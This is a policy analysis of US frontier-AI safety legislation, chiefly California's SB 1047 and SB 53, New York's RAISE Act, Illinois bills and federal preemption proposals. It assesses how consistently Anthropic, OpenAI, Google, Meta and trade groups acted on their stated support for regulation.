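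Anthropic made the strongest argument against penalties before harm. It had spent months writing its own safety policy, and applying the policy to its first product launch exposed many ambiguities. If the company that wrote the rules found them unclear, a state agency might well enforce the wrong ones. But liability after harm deters a company only up to the amount it can pay, and a catastrophe that kills thousands could cost far more than the developer is worth. The law also punishes drunk drivers who have not yet hit anyone. By the end of August, legislators had largely conceded the point on penalties, so it was a much weaker reason to oppose the final bill than the July version.

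Open models raise a different problem because a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot stop others from copying the model and removing its safeguards. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* reported critics' fears that liability would discourage companies like Meta from releasing such models, which many startups rely on because they cannot afford to train their own. The concern extended beyond the large companies. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024) supported the bill's goals but asked for changes to protect open-source developers.

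The final text only partly answered them. The shutdown duty covered only copies under the developer's control, but the duty of reasonable care extended to modified versions, and the wording left it unclear whether those included a copy that someone else fine-tuned for under $10 million. Supporters could fairly reply that if removing a model's safeguards makes it capable of mass murder, its developer should consider that before publishing it. The objection was serious coming from Meta, which publishes its models' weights, but much weaker coming from OpenAI, whose leading models were closed.

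Critics also called the duties vague. "Reasonable care" and "unreasonable risk" leave a lot to judges, and Meta was right that the industry had no settled standards for testing. But courts have applied reasonable care to doctors, drivers and manufacturers for generations. More precise wording would have meant the state writing technical rules, which Anthropic wanted to avoid. A company can reasonably object to vague duties or to prescriptive ones, but one that objects to both should explain what it would accept.

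### How to tell an objection from an excuse

Lovely criticised the developers for wanting regulation, "but just not this regulation". If a company finds a disqualifying fault in every bill, its general support for regulation has no practical effect. But one bill cannot establish that pattern. KQED reported that OpenAI supported another California bill that year, AB 3211, which would have required labels on AI-generated content. That counts against the claim that OpenAI opposed all regulation, though labelling has little to do with catastrophic risks.

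One sign of good faith is a list of specific amendments, and Anthropic supplied a long one. OpenAI's letter mentions months of contact with Wiener's staff, so the company may have suggested changes in private, but it proposed none publicly. Amendments can also severely weaken a bill, so it matters how much of the company's stated position would remain in it. Anthropic's amendments would have kept the requirement to publish a plan and punished companies for lying about it, but they would have removed most of the state's power to act before a disaster. The remaining duties would have changed little for Anthropic, which already had such a plan, and mattered more for competitors without one.

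Legislators also need to know what a concession will get them. Anthropic promised to support the bill if all its amendments went in and said it "may or may not" if only some did. It got roughly half of them and moved roughly halfway toward support. That was consistent with what it had said, but the concessions were less useful to Wiener because Anthropic didn't ask the governor to sign the bill. Anthropic has since described the bill more harshly. When it endorsed SB 53, Wiener's lighter successor bill, in 2025, it criticised the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Yet in August 2024 it had praised SB 1047 for leaving the details of safety plans to the companies. The audit rules might justify some of the later criticism, but the two descriptions are hard to reconcile.

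A company that rejects a bill's whole approach can still show good faith by supporting a different bill. OpenAI named three federal bills it supported. It said one would give congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, another would widen access to research computing, and the third would fund AI education. These may all be good ideas, but as OpenAI described them, none would have required a developer to test a model or withhold a dangerous one, so they were not a federal substitute for SB 1047, let alone for licensing.

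Finally, a company with a sound objection has little need to misdescribe the bill. Andreessen Horowitz claimed that developers would have to certify that their models could not cause harm, but Lovely found that the text at the time said "reasonable assurance" did not mean certainty. The California Chamber of Commerce still warned in September of liability "regardless of culpability", although by then the bill's main duty was to take reasonable care and penalties required a violation. OpenAI's prediction of an exodus is harder to call false because it was about the future. But Saunders and Kokotajlo noted that the bill would have applied to anyone doing business in California, wherever they were based, which removed much of the reason to leave. They also recalled that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the EU AI Act, and it did not leave Europe.

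## California's SB 53: who backed the weaker bill

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts how California should regulate frontier models. One of its three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed the bill. In June 2025 the group recommended a "trust but verify" approach, with more disclosure by companies and more checking by outsiders. Senator Wiener then revised his new bill, SB 53, to follow the group's recommendations. SB 53 kept the transparency rules of SB 1047 and dropped its liability for catastrophic harm. A company that had objected only to the harsher parts of the earlier bill could therefore support SB 53.

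An early version passed the state Senate 37–0. The final version passed 29–8 on 13 September, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September. Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) cites the federal government's failure to pass a comprehensive AI policy as one reason for the law.

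### What the law requires

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, gives the fullest account of the bill. The main duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, what it does about them, how it protects its models from theft and whether it uses outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The law does not specify which precautions are sufficient.

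A large developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments. Roughly every three months, it must send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally. All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. They may not punish employees who work on these risks for reporting a serious danger or a violation. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which is at most 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company that meets the threshold.

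SB 53 omits the ban on releasing dangerous models and the requirement for a shutdown capability that SB 1047 would have imposed. It also "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems", according to *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

Legislators weakened the bill further on 5 September, about a week before the final vote. They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. They raised the revenue threshold, previously $100 million, and dropped whistleblower protection for contractors, who include many outside testers. They also narrowed the definition of an incident, so developers need not report the theft of model weights unless someone is hurt or killed. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* concluded that enforcement was now "more 'trust'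 than 'verify'", since it would depend largely on insiders speaking up.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection attributes these cuts to "opposition concerns" but does not say whose. Transformer reported that companies were complaining mostly in Wiener's office rather than in public. Outsiders cannot tell who got the audits removed from SB 53, although they can compare Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047 with that bill line by line.

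### How much the companies already did

Wiener's office said the bill would write the companies' voluntary commitments into law. That is accurate for the published documents, but less so for the rest.

| Duty in SB 53 | Existing voluntary practice | What the law added |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had published similar policies | Penalties for breaking their own policy |
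| Publish a report with each new model | Most released "system cards" or "model cards", in varying detail | A minimum list of contents |
| Report critical incidents | A promise in Seoul to work toward sharing information | Deadlines and a state office to report to |
| Protect whistleblowers | No promise in Seoul | Legal protection and an anonymous internal channel |

Most frontier developers had already signed at least the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which, like SB 53, calls for a safety framework. Under the EU rules, a company gives this framework to a government agency, while California makes the company publish it. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security details if they describe what kind of material they removed and why.

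The main change was therefore that a company could no longer drop or ignore its own safety policy without consequences. This is useful because competition gives every developer a reason to neglect safety. But companies that already had a policy had to change little to comply, so their support for the bill is weak evidence that they would accept stricter rules. Opposition to such a mild bill is harder to explain as a dispute over details.

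### Company positions in 2024 and 2025

The table compares positions on the two bills up to Newsom's decision on each.

| Company or group | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support if amended; later said benefits "likely outweigh" costs | Support |
| OpenAI | Opposed | No registered position; asked for an alternative way to comply |
| Google | Oppose unless amended | None in its own name |
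| Meta | "Concerns" | None |
| xAI | Endorsed by Elon Musk | None |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed | Oppose unless amended |
| TechNet | Opposed | Oppose unless amended |
| Chamber of Progress | Opposed | Opposed |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the amendments. It plainly urged California to pass the bill, which it had never done with SB 1047. It still thought that frontier safety was "best addressed at the federal level", but argued that AI would advance before Washington reached agreement. The change fits its objections in 2024, when it asked for 15 days to report incidents and asked that penalties, where no harm had yet occurred, be limited mainly to missing or dishonest safety plans. SB 53 is close to both requests.

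Anthropic also warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models, and wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules. It did not ask for the audits to be restored, or for the liability it had proposed in 2024 for companies whose weak safety plans contributed to a catastrophe. Its endorsement was consistent with its stated position, but the bill lacked one of the main incentives in its earlier proposal. In December it became the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

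Meta said nothing publicly for or against the bill before Newsom signed it. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that a Meta spokesperson then called the law "a positive step" toward balanced regulation. KQED took this as a sign that other developers had "got behind" Wiener's effort. That is too generous, because praise after the signing could not help the bill pass.

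The Assembly analysis lists Google as neither a supporter nor an opponent of SB 53. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, found no position from Google itself, only opposition from TechNet, which represents Google. This does not prove that Google wanted the bill to fail, but Google had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, the bill had a good chance of passing, and Google could easily have written a letter. Because it didn't, TechNet's position was the only one legislators had from Google's side. xAI was also silent, although Musk had endorsed the much stricter SB 1047.

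### OpenAI's letter to Newsom

On 11 August 2025 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom. His letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), does not mention SB 53, though that was the main frontier safety bill before the legislature. Lehane's central request is that California treat a developer as compliant with "its state requirements" if it signs a "parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's Code of Practice, or enters a "safety-oriented agreement" with a relevant federal agency.

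Under the letter's proposal, a company could qualify with a federal agreement alone, without signing the EU Code. The Code at least resembles SB 53, but the letter does not specify what a federal agreement would have to contain. OpenAI had already committed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, evaluate its models for capabilities relevant to national security. Such an agreement need not require a company to publish a safety framework, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. A company would also qualify by signing either document, whether or not it then complied. Since OpenAI had announced that it would sign the Code as well, it would have met California's requirements by both routes before they took effect.

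Lehane argued that federal and international bodies can run tests that a state cannot, including some that require sensitive information and national security expertise. This is a good argument against a state testing agency, but SB 53 did not create one. It required developers to publish their own plans and results. Lehane also wanted California to spare small developers from liability and heavy compliance costs. SB 53 created no new liability for harms and already applied its main duties only to large companies.

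A better argument is that companies shouldn't have to file the same information under several regimes. SB 53 partly dealt with this by letting a system card serve as the transparency report. The final bill also allowed the state's Office of Emergency Services to recognise federal rules that are at least as strict as California's and aim at catastrophic risks. The Assembly analysis discusses this power under incident reporting. OpenAI therefore got a version of harmonisation, but without the part that would have excused it from the law. Lehane later wrote that OpenAI had "worked to improve" the bill and that the final text offered a clearer path to federal standards. No public evidence shows whether OpenAI's letter led to the provision on federal rules.

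OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said in October: "We did not oppose SB53; we provided comments for harmonization with other standards." Formally he was right, as OpenAI had registered no position, and Future of Life Institute staff recorded it as having "no public stance". But TechNet, which asked for much smaller changes, such as 60 days to correct violations, did register as an opponent. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, a nonprofit that co-sponsored SB 53, described the letter as an attempt to "gut the bill". OpenAI objected less to having a law than to being covered by it, and for companies in its position Calvin's phrase fairly describes the letter's effect, whatever the intention.

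The letter was consistent with OpenAI's long-standing preference for federal rules. OpenAI (2025) published it the day after sending it, with a post warning against a "patchwork of state rules", and so was more open than it had been with its private paper on the EU AI Act. But Altman had asked Congress for mandatory licences in 2023, and the letter's proposal would have let a voluntary federal agreement replace binding state duties. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher quoted by Transformer, complained that OpenAI had never set out coherent principles for federal regulation and suspected that it just wanted fewer bills. After SB 53 was signed, OpenAI said it was "pleased" with the path toward harmonisation, and in 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law.

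### The trade groups disagree with their members

The California Chamber of Commerce said in 2024 that there was "no fixing" SB 1047. In a 2025 joint letter with TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), it thanked Wiener for his amendments and asked for more. The groups objected to special whistleblower rules for one industry and to fines of up to $1 million for what might be paperwork errors. They also worried that hackers or foreign governments could obtain the risk summaries sent to the state. These complaints are specific enough for a legislator to act on, so some of the earlier hostility, at least from the Chamber, seems to have been about the details.

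Their first objection was that SB 53 covered too few companies. In the letter, they argued that small developers can build dangerous models, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek. Newsom's experts had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size. The point is sound, but Anthropic had praised the bill for focusing on large companies, and OpenAI had asked Newsom to exempt small ones. Both had belonged to TechNet in 2024. If they were still members, TechNet was objecting to a feature that both wanted.

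Other opponents disliked the whole approach. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright. Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, said it had some thoughtful provisions for startups but objected to "regulating how the technology is developed", much as NetChoice had objected to SB 1047. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the CCIA joined the Chamber of Progress in asking Newsom for a veto. The Future of Life Institute lists the CCIA among the groups affiliated with Meta, which praised the law the CCIA had tried to stop.

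### The subpoenas

In August 2025, while legislators were debating SB 53, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home at dinner time with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding documents. Encode, which had three full-time employees, received another. OpenAI issued both in the lawsuit Musk had brought to stop it from becoming a for-profit company. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments.

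Calvin kept quiet about the demand for his messages on the bill until Newsom had signed it. He told Goldman (2025, *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*) that he did not want a fight with OpenAI to overshadow the legislation. Kwon responded by publishing the list of nine requests, which the blogger thezvi transcribed in *OpenAI #15*. Several concern Musk's involvement in Encode or donations from him. Others are for the identities of all of Encode's funders and all its documents about OpenAI's governance. The seventh is for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", including any coordination with Musk.

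*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits received subpoenas. They were linked mostly by their criticism of OpenAI's restructuring rather than by work on SB 53. The Midas Project, a watchdog with one employee, also supported SB 53, but its subpoena did not mention the bill. A subpoena to Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, however, reportedly sought everything about SB 1047 and AB 501, a bill that might have blocked OpenAI's conversion.

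Calvin believed that OpenAI was using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics. Encode says it has never received funding from Musk, and it refused to hand over documents. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee he had spoken to about the restructuring. Insurers later refused to cover the Midas Project, and at least one explicitly cited the dispute. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and said the company could and should work on bills like SB 53.

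Kwon replied that subpoenas are routine when an outside group joins a lawsuit, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether competitors were funding Encode. He said lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate. OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary accused the groups of avoiding the question of "who is really funding them", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

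This explains the questions about Musk quite well, since OpenAI had accused him of harassing it, and evidence that he was secretly paying its critics might have helped its case. It doesn't explain why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state bill that had no connection to him. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later campaigned with several of the subpoenaed groups, pointed out that Encode's brief already disclosed funding information and that at least three of the other groups had filed no brief in the case. The court also had doubts about the breadth of OpenAI's demands. In August, a judge remarked on the "scope of the discovery" the company was attempting. *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (Koenig, 2025) reported that on 29 August a magistrate judge blocked further inquiry into Musk's offer to buy OpenAI and Meta's part in it. That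 ruling did not decide whether the nonprofits' subpoenas were proper.

None of this proves that OpenAI's leaders set out to punish supporters of SB 53. The journalist Timothy Lee, quoted by thezvi, thought it plausible that the company had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. But Kwon defended the requests instead of withdrawing the one about the bill. If Encode had complied, OpenAI would have obtained its opponents' private conversations with legislators, and possibly with OpenAI's own former staff, about a law meant to protect whistleblowers. The requests would not have appeared in any lobbying report, and they became public only because the recipients talked about them and Kwon published the text.

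## New York, Illinois and Congress: which level of government should make the rules

In its letter about SB 53, OpenAI asked California to accept a federal agreement in place of the state's own rules. Congress could go further and void those rules and similar laws in every other state. Asking Congress to do this is consistent with supporting safety regulation if the company wants one strict national law to replace the state ones.

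### Floors, ceilings and moratoriums

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also forbid states from regulating a subject at all. A federal floor lets states set stricter rules, as many do with the minimum wage, while a federal ceiling does not. A moratorium suspends state laws for a set period, with or without federal rules to replace them.

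A federal floor would let California bring back the audits it dropped from SB 53. But it would not give companies uniform rules, so developers that favour preemption generally want a ceiling. A ceiling would improve safety for now if it were stricter than today's state laws and reduce it if it were laxer, but either way it would stop states from responding to new dangers.

The wording of a preemption clause determines how many state laws it voids. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, compares several formulas. A clause covering every state law "relating to" AI would void almost any that mentioned it. The federal law on spam email uses the narrower phrase "expressly regulates", which covers only state laws that explicitly name the preempted subject. But courts often consider what a law does as well as what it says. When California banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated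 pigs, the Supreme Court struck the ban down because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. A state therefore probably couldn't save a preempted rule on training AI models by rewriting it as a rule on selling them.

### From a bare moratorium to a federal safety bill

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have blocked most state laws restricting AI while sparing those that made AI easier to use. It contained no federal safety duties. Negotiators tried cutting it to five years, but in July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from the bill.

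President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. But an executive order cannot void a state law, so in March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page framework asking it to preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" on AI. Proskauer's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* reports that the White House wanted a law by the end of the year. The framework would have barred states from regulating AI development. Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* found that the only new duties it offered for developers in exchange were on child safety, and that it included no safety testing of frontier models.

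Later proposals offered much more. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft Great American AI Act that combined preemption with safety duties modelled on the state laws. They introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported on a Senate draft that went further.

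| Proposal | State laws it would stop | What developers would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws restricting AI, for ten years | Nothing |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development, and others imposing "undue burdens" | Protect children, mainly through age checks and limits on sexual content |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents and undergo independent audits |
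| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Laws on transparency, audits and reporting of catastrophic risks, with no end date | Similar duties, with a way for the government to halt a release |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws | Meet a duty of care, with government power to block unsafe models |

Congress had enacted none of these by early December 2026. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the mixture of state laws to outlast the change in control, though the new majority could also bring a federal standard. Companies must keep obeying the state laws in the meantime, as Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026) points out.

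### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The New York bill was considerably stricter than SB 53. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), it would have required transparency and incident reports, and barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks. Technology trade groups, including TechNet and the CCIA, opposed the bill.

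Anthropic took no official position, but its co-founder Jack Clark criticised the bill on X. He thought its definitions were too broad, its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents was too short, and its multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations could endanger smaller companies. State senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that he had written it to exclude small companies. Gounardes had the stronger argument, because the bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Clark's complaint about the deadline was at least consistent with Anthropic's letter on SB 1047, which had asked for 15 days. But in 2026 Anthropic endorsed an Illinois bill with the same 72-hour deadline, so the deadline can't have been a decisive objection.

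Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order, on condition that legislators amend it to resemble SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on dangerous releases and cut the maximum fine for repeat violations from $30 million to $3 million. New York also dropped an audit requirement after negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence", according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), which does not name the companies. The state kept the 72-hour deadline and gave its Department of Financial Services some power to write further rules. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law once Hochul had signed it, which, like Meta's praise for SB 53, was too late to help the bill pass.

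### Two fights in Illinois

In Illinois, OpenAI backed and Anthropic opposed SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from liability if their models caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The protection extended to disasters involving chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A developer would lose this protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer also had to publish a safety plan, but *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that the bill contained no way of enforcing this. A developer could skip the safety protocol for a new model if it expected no material difference from one it had already evaluated, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*.

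OpenAI supported the bill, saying it would reduce the risk of serious harm while getting the technology to people and businesses. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed SB 3261. That bill would have required safety and child-protection plans, set up incident reporting and made developers liable for certain harms to children.

Limits on liability can be reasonable. US law caps what nuclear operators must pay after an accident, but it requires them to carry insurance and contribute to a shared compensation fund. SB 3444 required far less of AI developers. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the trade-off "pretty indefensible".

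OpenAI's support for SB 3444 fits poorly with its warnings about catastrophic risk, since the bill would have weakened developers' financial reason to prevent those catastrophes. It also undercuts the company's argument against SB 1047 that rules for frontier models should be federal. OpenAI told Munis that it would work with states until Congress acted. That policy is sensible, but it does not explain why a state should grant immunity before there is a strong law to replace the threat of lawsuits. Anthropic's opposition was more consistent with its record, since its letter on SB 1047 had proposed the kind of liability that SB 3444 would have limited.

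The two companies then both endorsed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Daily Herald reported that only five senators voted against the bill and that the House passed it unanimously. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It resembles the California and New York laws but adds the annual independent audits that both states had dropped. Their endorsements are more informative than their praise for the RAISE Act because the companies backed a new duty while legislators could still have removed it.

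NetChoice, the CCIA and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 315, arguing that there were no certified auditors or settled methods for auditing AI developers. The NYU Stern Center replied that the audit requirement doesn't begin until 2028, which leaves time to develop both. It also pointed out that auditors will check only whether a developer follows its own safety framework, not whether the framework is any good. Some companies' promises are too vague to audit.

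### What the companies have asked Congress for

In its March 2025 submission for the White House's AI Action Plan, Google asked the administration to support preempting state laws that affect frontier models. That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the ten-year moratorium. If the report is right, Google's lobbying is hard to reconcile with Sundar Pichai's statement that AI needs regulation, because the moratorium would have removed state rules without adding federal ones. However, a report about lobbyists is weaker evidence than a signed letter, and it does not show what each company said.

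OpenAI made a similar request in its own March 2025 submission, proposing that companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government get relief from state rules. Its letter to Newsom five months later applied the same idea to California. By 2026 it had changed its approach, supporting SB 315 and telling Munis it hoped state laws would "inform a national framework", a strategy it calls "reverse federalism".

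Anthropic opposed the moratorium. In a New York Times article in June 2025, Dario Amodei called it "too blunt an instrument" and warned that AI was advancing too quickly for a ten-year ban on state action. In the same article he proposed a federal transparency law that could eventually replace state laws, so Anthropic's later calls for a national standard are less of a reversal than its opposition to the moratorium might suggest. When Anthropic published its plan for complying with SB 53 that December, it said it had "long advocated for a federal framework".

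Anthropic came to want more in exchange for preemption than Amodei did in 2025, when a federal transparency law would have been enough for him. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) said that Congress should not preempt state law without a federal regime at least as strong as "the strongest measures proposed in this framework". Those measures include testing for catastrophic risks, independent evaluation and some way to block or deter dangerous releases. Even then, it said, preemption should cover only the specific safety functions that Congress takes over, and complying with the federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that AI has progressed so fast that transparency alone is no longer enough.

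This condition is now more demanding than the one Amodei set, and the duties would fall on Anthropic itself. But the framework offers several ways to block dangerous models, some much stronger than others, and lets policymakers begin with a "lighter-touch model", so it is unclear which version a federal law would have to match before Anthropic accepted preemption. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sets out almost the same limits in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, but the wording is so similar that the two documents shouldn't count as independent support for each other.

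### The case for one national law

Developers train a model once and release it across the country, so a state that regulates training makes policy for people in other states, who didn't elect its legislators. If two states imposed incompatible requirements, a company could hardly train a separate model for each. Obernolte and Trahan also argue in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government) that the risks cross state lines.

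Bullock adds that states lack the staff and legal powers to make their own laws work well. In Illinois, developers will choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to compete on leniency, and the state has no explicit authority to write detailed rules against this. Under the June draft, a federal agency would license auditors and set rules on conflicts of interest. In California, Bullock notes, xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety framework, despite Musk's frequent warnings about superintelligence, and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. The draft would let the Commerce Department set a minimum standard for these frameworks.

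The export controls that made Anthropic's models unavailable in June 2026 strengthen this argument. The government had no law designed for dangerous models, so it used powers meant for something else, and Bullock says the company got no due process. More state laws would not have solved that problem, because national security decisions belong to the federal government.

The more common complaint, that companies can't keep up with conflicting state rules, is weaker for frontier safety. Lawyers disagree about whether the state laws form a patchwork. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) say in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that the Illinois law adds to one, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states as using the same core template. The second description fits the frontier laws better. California gives developers 15 days to report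 most incidents and the other two states give them 72 hours, but a company that reports within 72 hours can meet all three deadlines, and the audits add work in only one state.

This could change if more states pass laws that differ in substance. Illinois legislators seem to worry about conflicting rules within their own state, since SB 315 forbids local governments to regulate AI. Nationally, Just Security counts nearly 100 AI measures in 38 states, which is a better example of a patchwork. But most of those measures would remain in force under a federal law that preempted only frontier safety rules, so a company that complains about all of them is asking for much more than a single safety standard.

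### Preemption without an adequate replacement

A national standard helps only if it does the job of the state laws it replaces. If Congress voids state safety duties without enacting comparable ones, developers face fewer rules than before, even if the bill's supporters call it a "framework". The 2025 moratorium would have done this, and the White House's plan largely would too. TheZvi, in *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, welcomed parts of that plan but rejected it because it would override state laws "in the most important places" and replace them with essentially nothing.

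Supporters of preemption often answer that ordinary law on negligence and defective products would still apply. But Just Security points out that AI companies sued over chatbots and suicide have argued in court that a chatbot is a service, so product liability law doesn't cover it, and that they owe no duty of care to users who treat it as a therapist. These arguments may be legally correct, but a company that makes them in court contradicts itself if it also tells legislators that existing law is sufficient.

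The FRONTIER Act is a harder case because it would impose substantial federal duties. Nat Purser of the auditing institute AVERI called it the strongest AI safety proposal yet and praised its narrower preemption, in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. The main objection, raised in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, is that state laws would lose force immediately, while the market of private auditors that the bill relies on would take years to build. The bill also sets no expiry date for preemption.

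Its lack of an expiry date matters because states have found it much easier to pass AI laws than Congress has. A federal standard written in 2026 might suit that year's models and still be the only one in force several generations later. Bullock thinks the June draft contained the best federal safety rules anyone had proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written, largely because it would have blocked laws that states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

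Its scope was also unclear. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws. Bullock expected courts to strike down more state laws than these, including a Texas ban on developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He thought most safety advocates would drop their opposition if the sponsors limited preemption to state laws that the bill replaced.

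### What a company should specify

A company that calls for a "single national standard" has said very little about safety. To show that its support for preemption fits its stated position, it should first name the federal duties it wants, which should be at least as strong as those it has said AI developers need. OpenAI's letter to Newsom did not do this. Altman called for licensing in 2023, so OpenAI would have to support strong federal duties to be consistent. Of the proposals in Congress, the Senate draft's power to block unsafe models seems closest to what he called for.

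The company should also say which state laws it wants Congress to void, by name or by function, and whether injured people could still sue under state law. It should accept that state duties remain in force until the federal ones are working, so that developers are always bound by one or the other. An expiry date would also help, because it would make Congress reconsider the bargain. Advocates of preemption can accept such terms. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* combined a three-year limit on preemption with a federal transparency duty for frontier developers.

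A company should also say what it will do if the bill changes. Legislators may weaken the safety duties during negotiations but keep the preemption clause, because much of the industry wants that clause most. A company that supported the bill for its safety rules should then publicly withdraw its support and ask its trade associations to do the same. Anthropic's framework commits the company to opposing preemption without a strong federal law, so outsiders can hold it to that. Its position would be easier to check if the company stated which of its enforcement options a bill must contain.

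## OpenAI's move toward binding rules in 2026

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published its own plan for a single national standard, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. In it, OpenAI asked Congress to impose binding duties on developers, who would have to publish safety frameworks, hire an outside auditor every year, protect unreleased models from theft and report critical incidents, with "enforceable consequences" if they failed. Less than a year earlier, OpenAI had asked California to excuse developers from state rules if they signed a voluntary agreement with a federal agency.

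### The June blueprint

The blueprint's main new proposal was that CAISI, the federal testing body, would evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it had enough money and expertise. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but OpenAI specified that its role was "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

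This is much weaker than the licence Altman had requested in 2023. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint, also contrasts it with the framework Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse a release. It points out that the deadline makes the evaluation only as strong as CAISI's capacity. A government could relax the rule by leaving the agency short of staff. Publication would still put some pressure on developers, since releasing a model against published federal advice would look bad in any later lawsuit. OpenAI also opposed "blanket safe harbors" from liability, which is hard to reconcile with its support for Illinois's SB 3444, although that bill attached some weak conditions.

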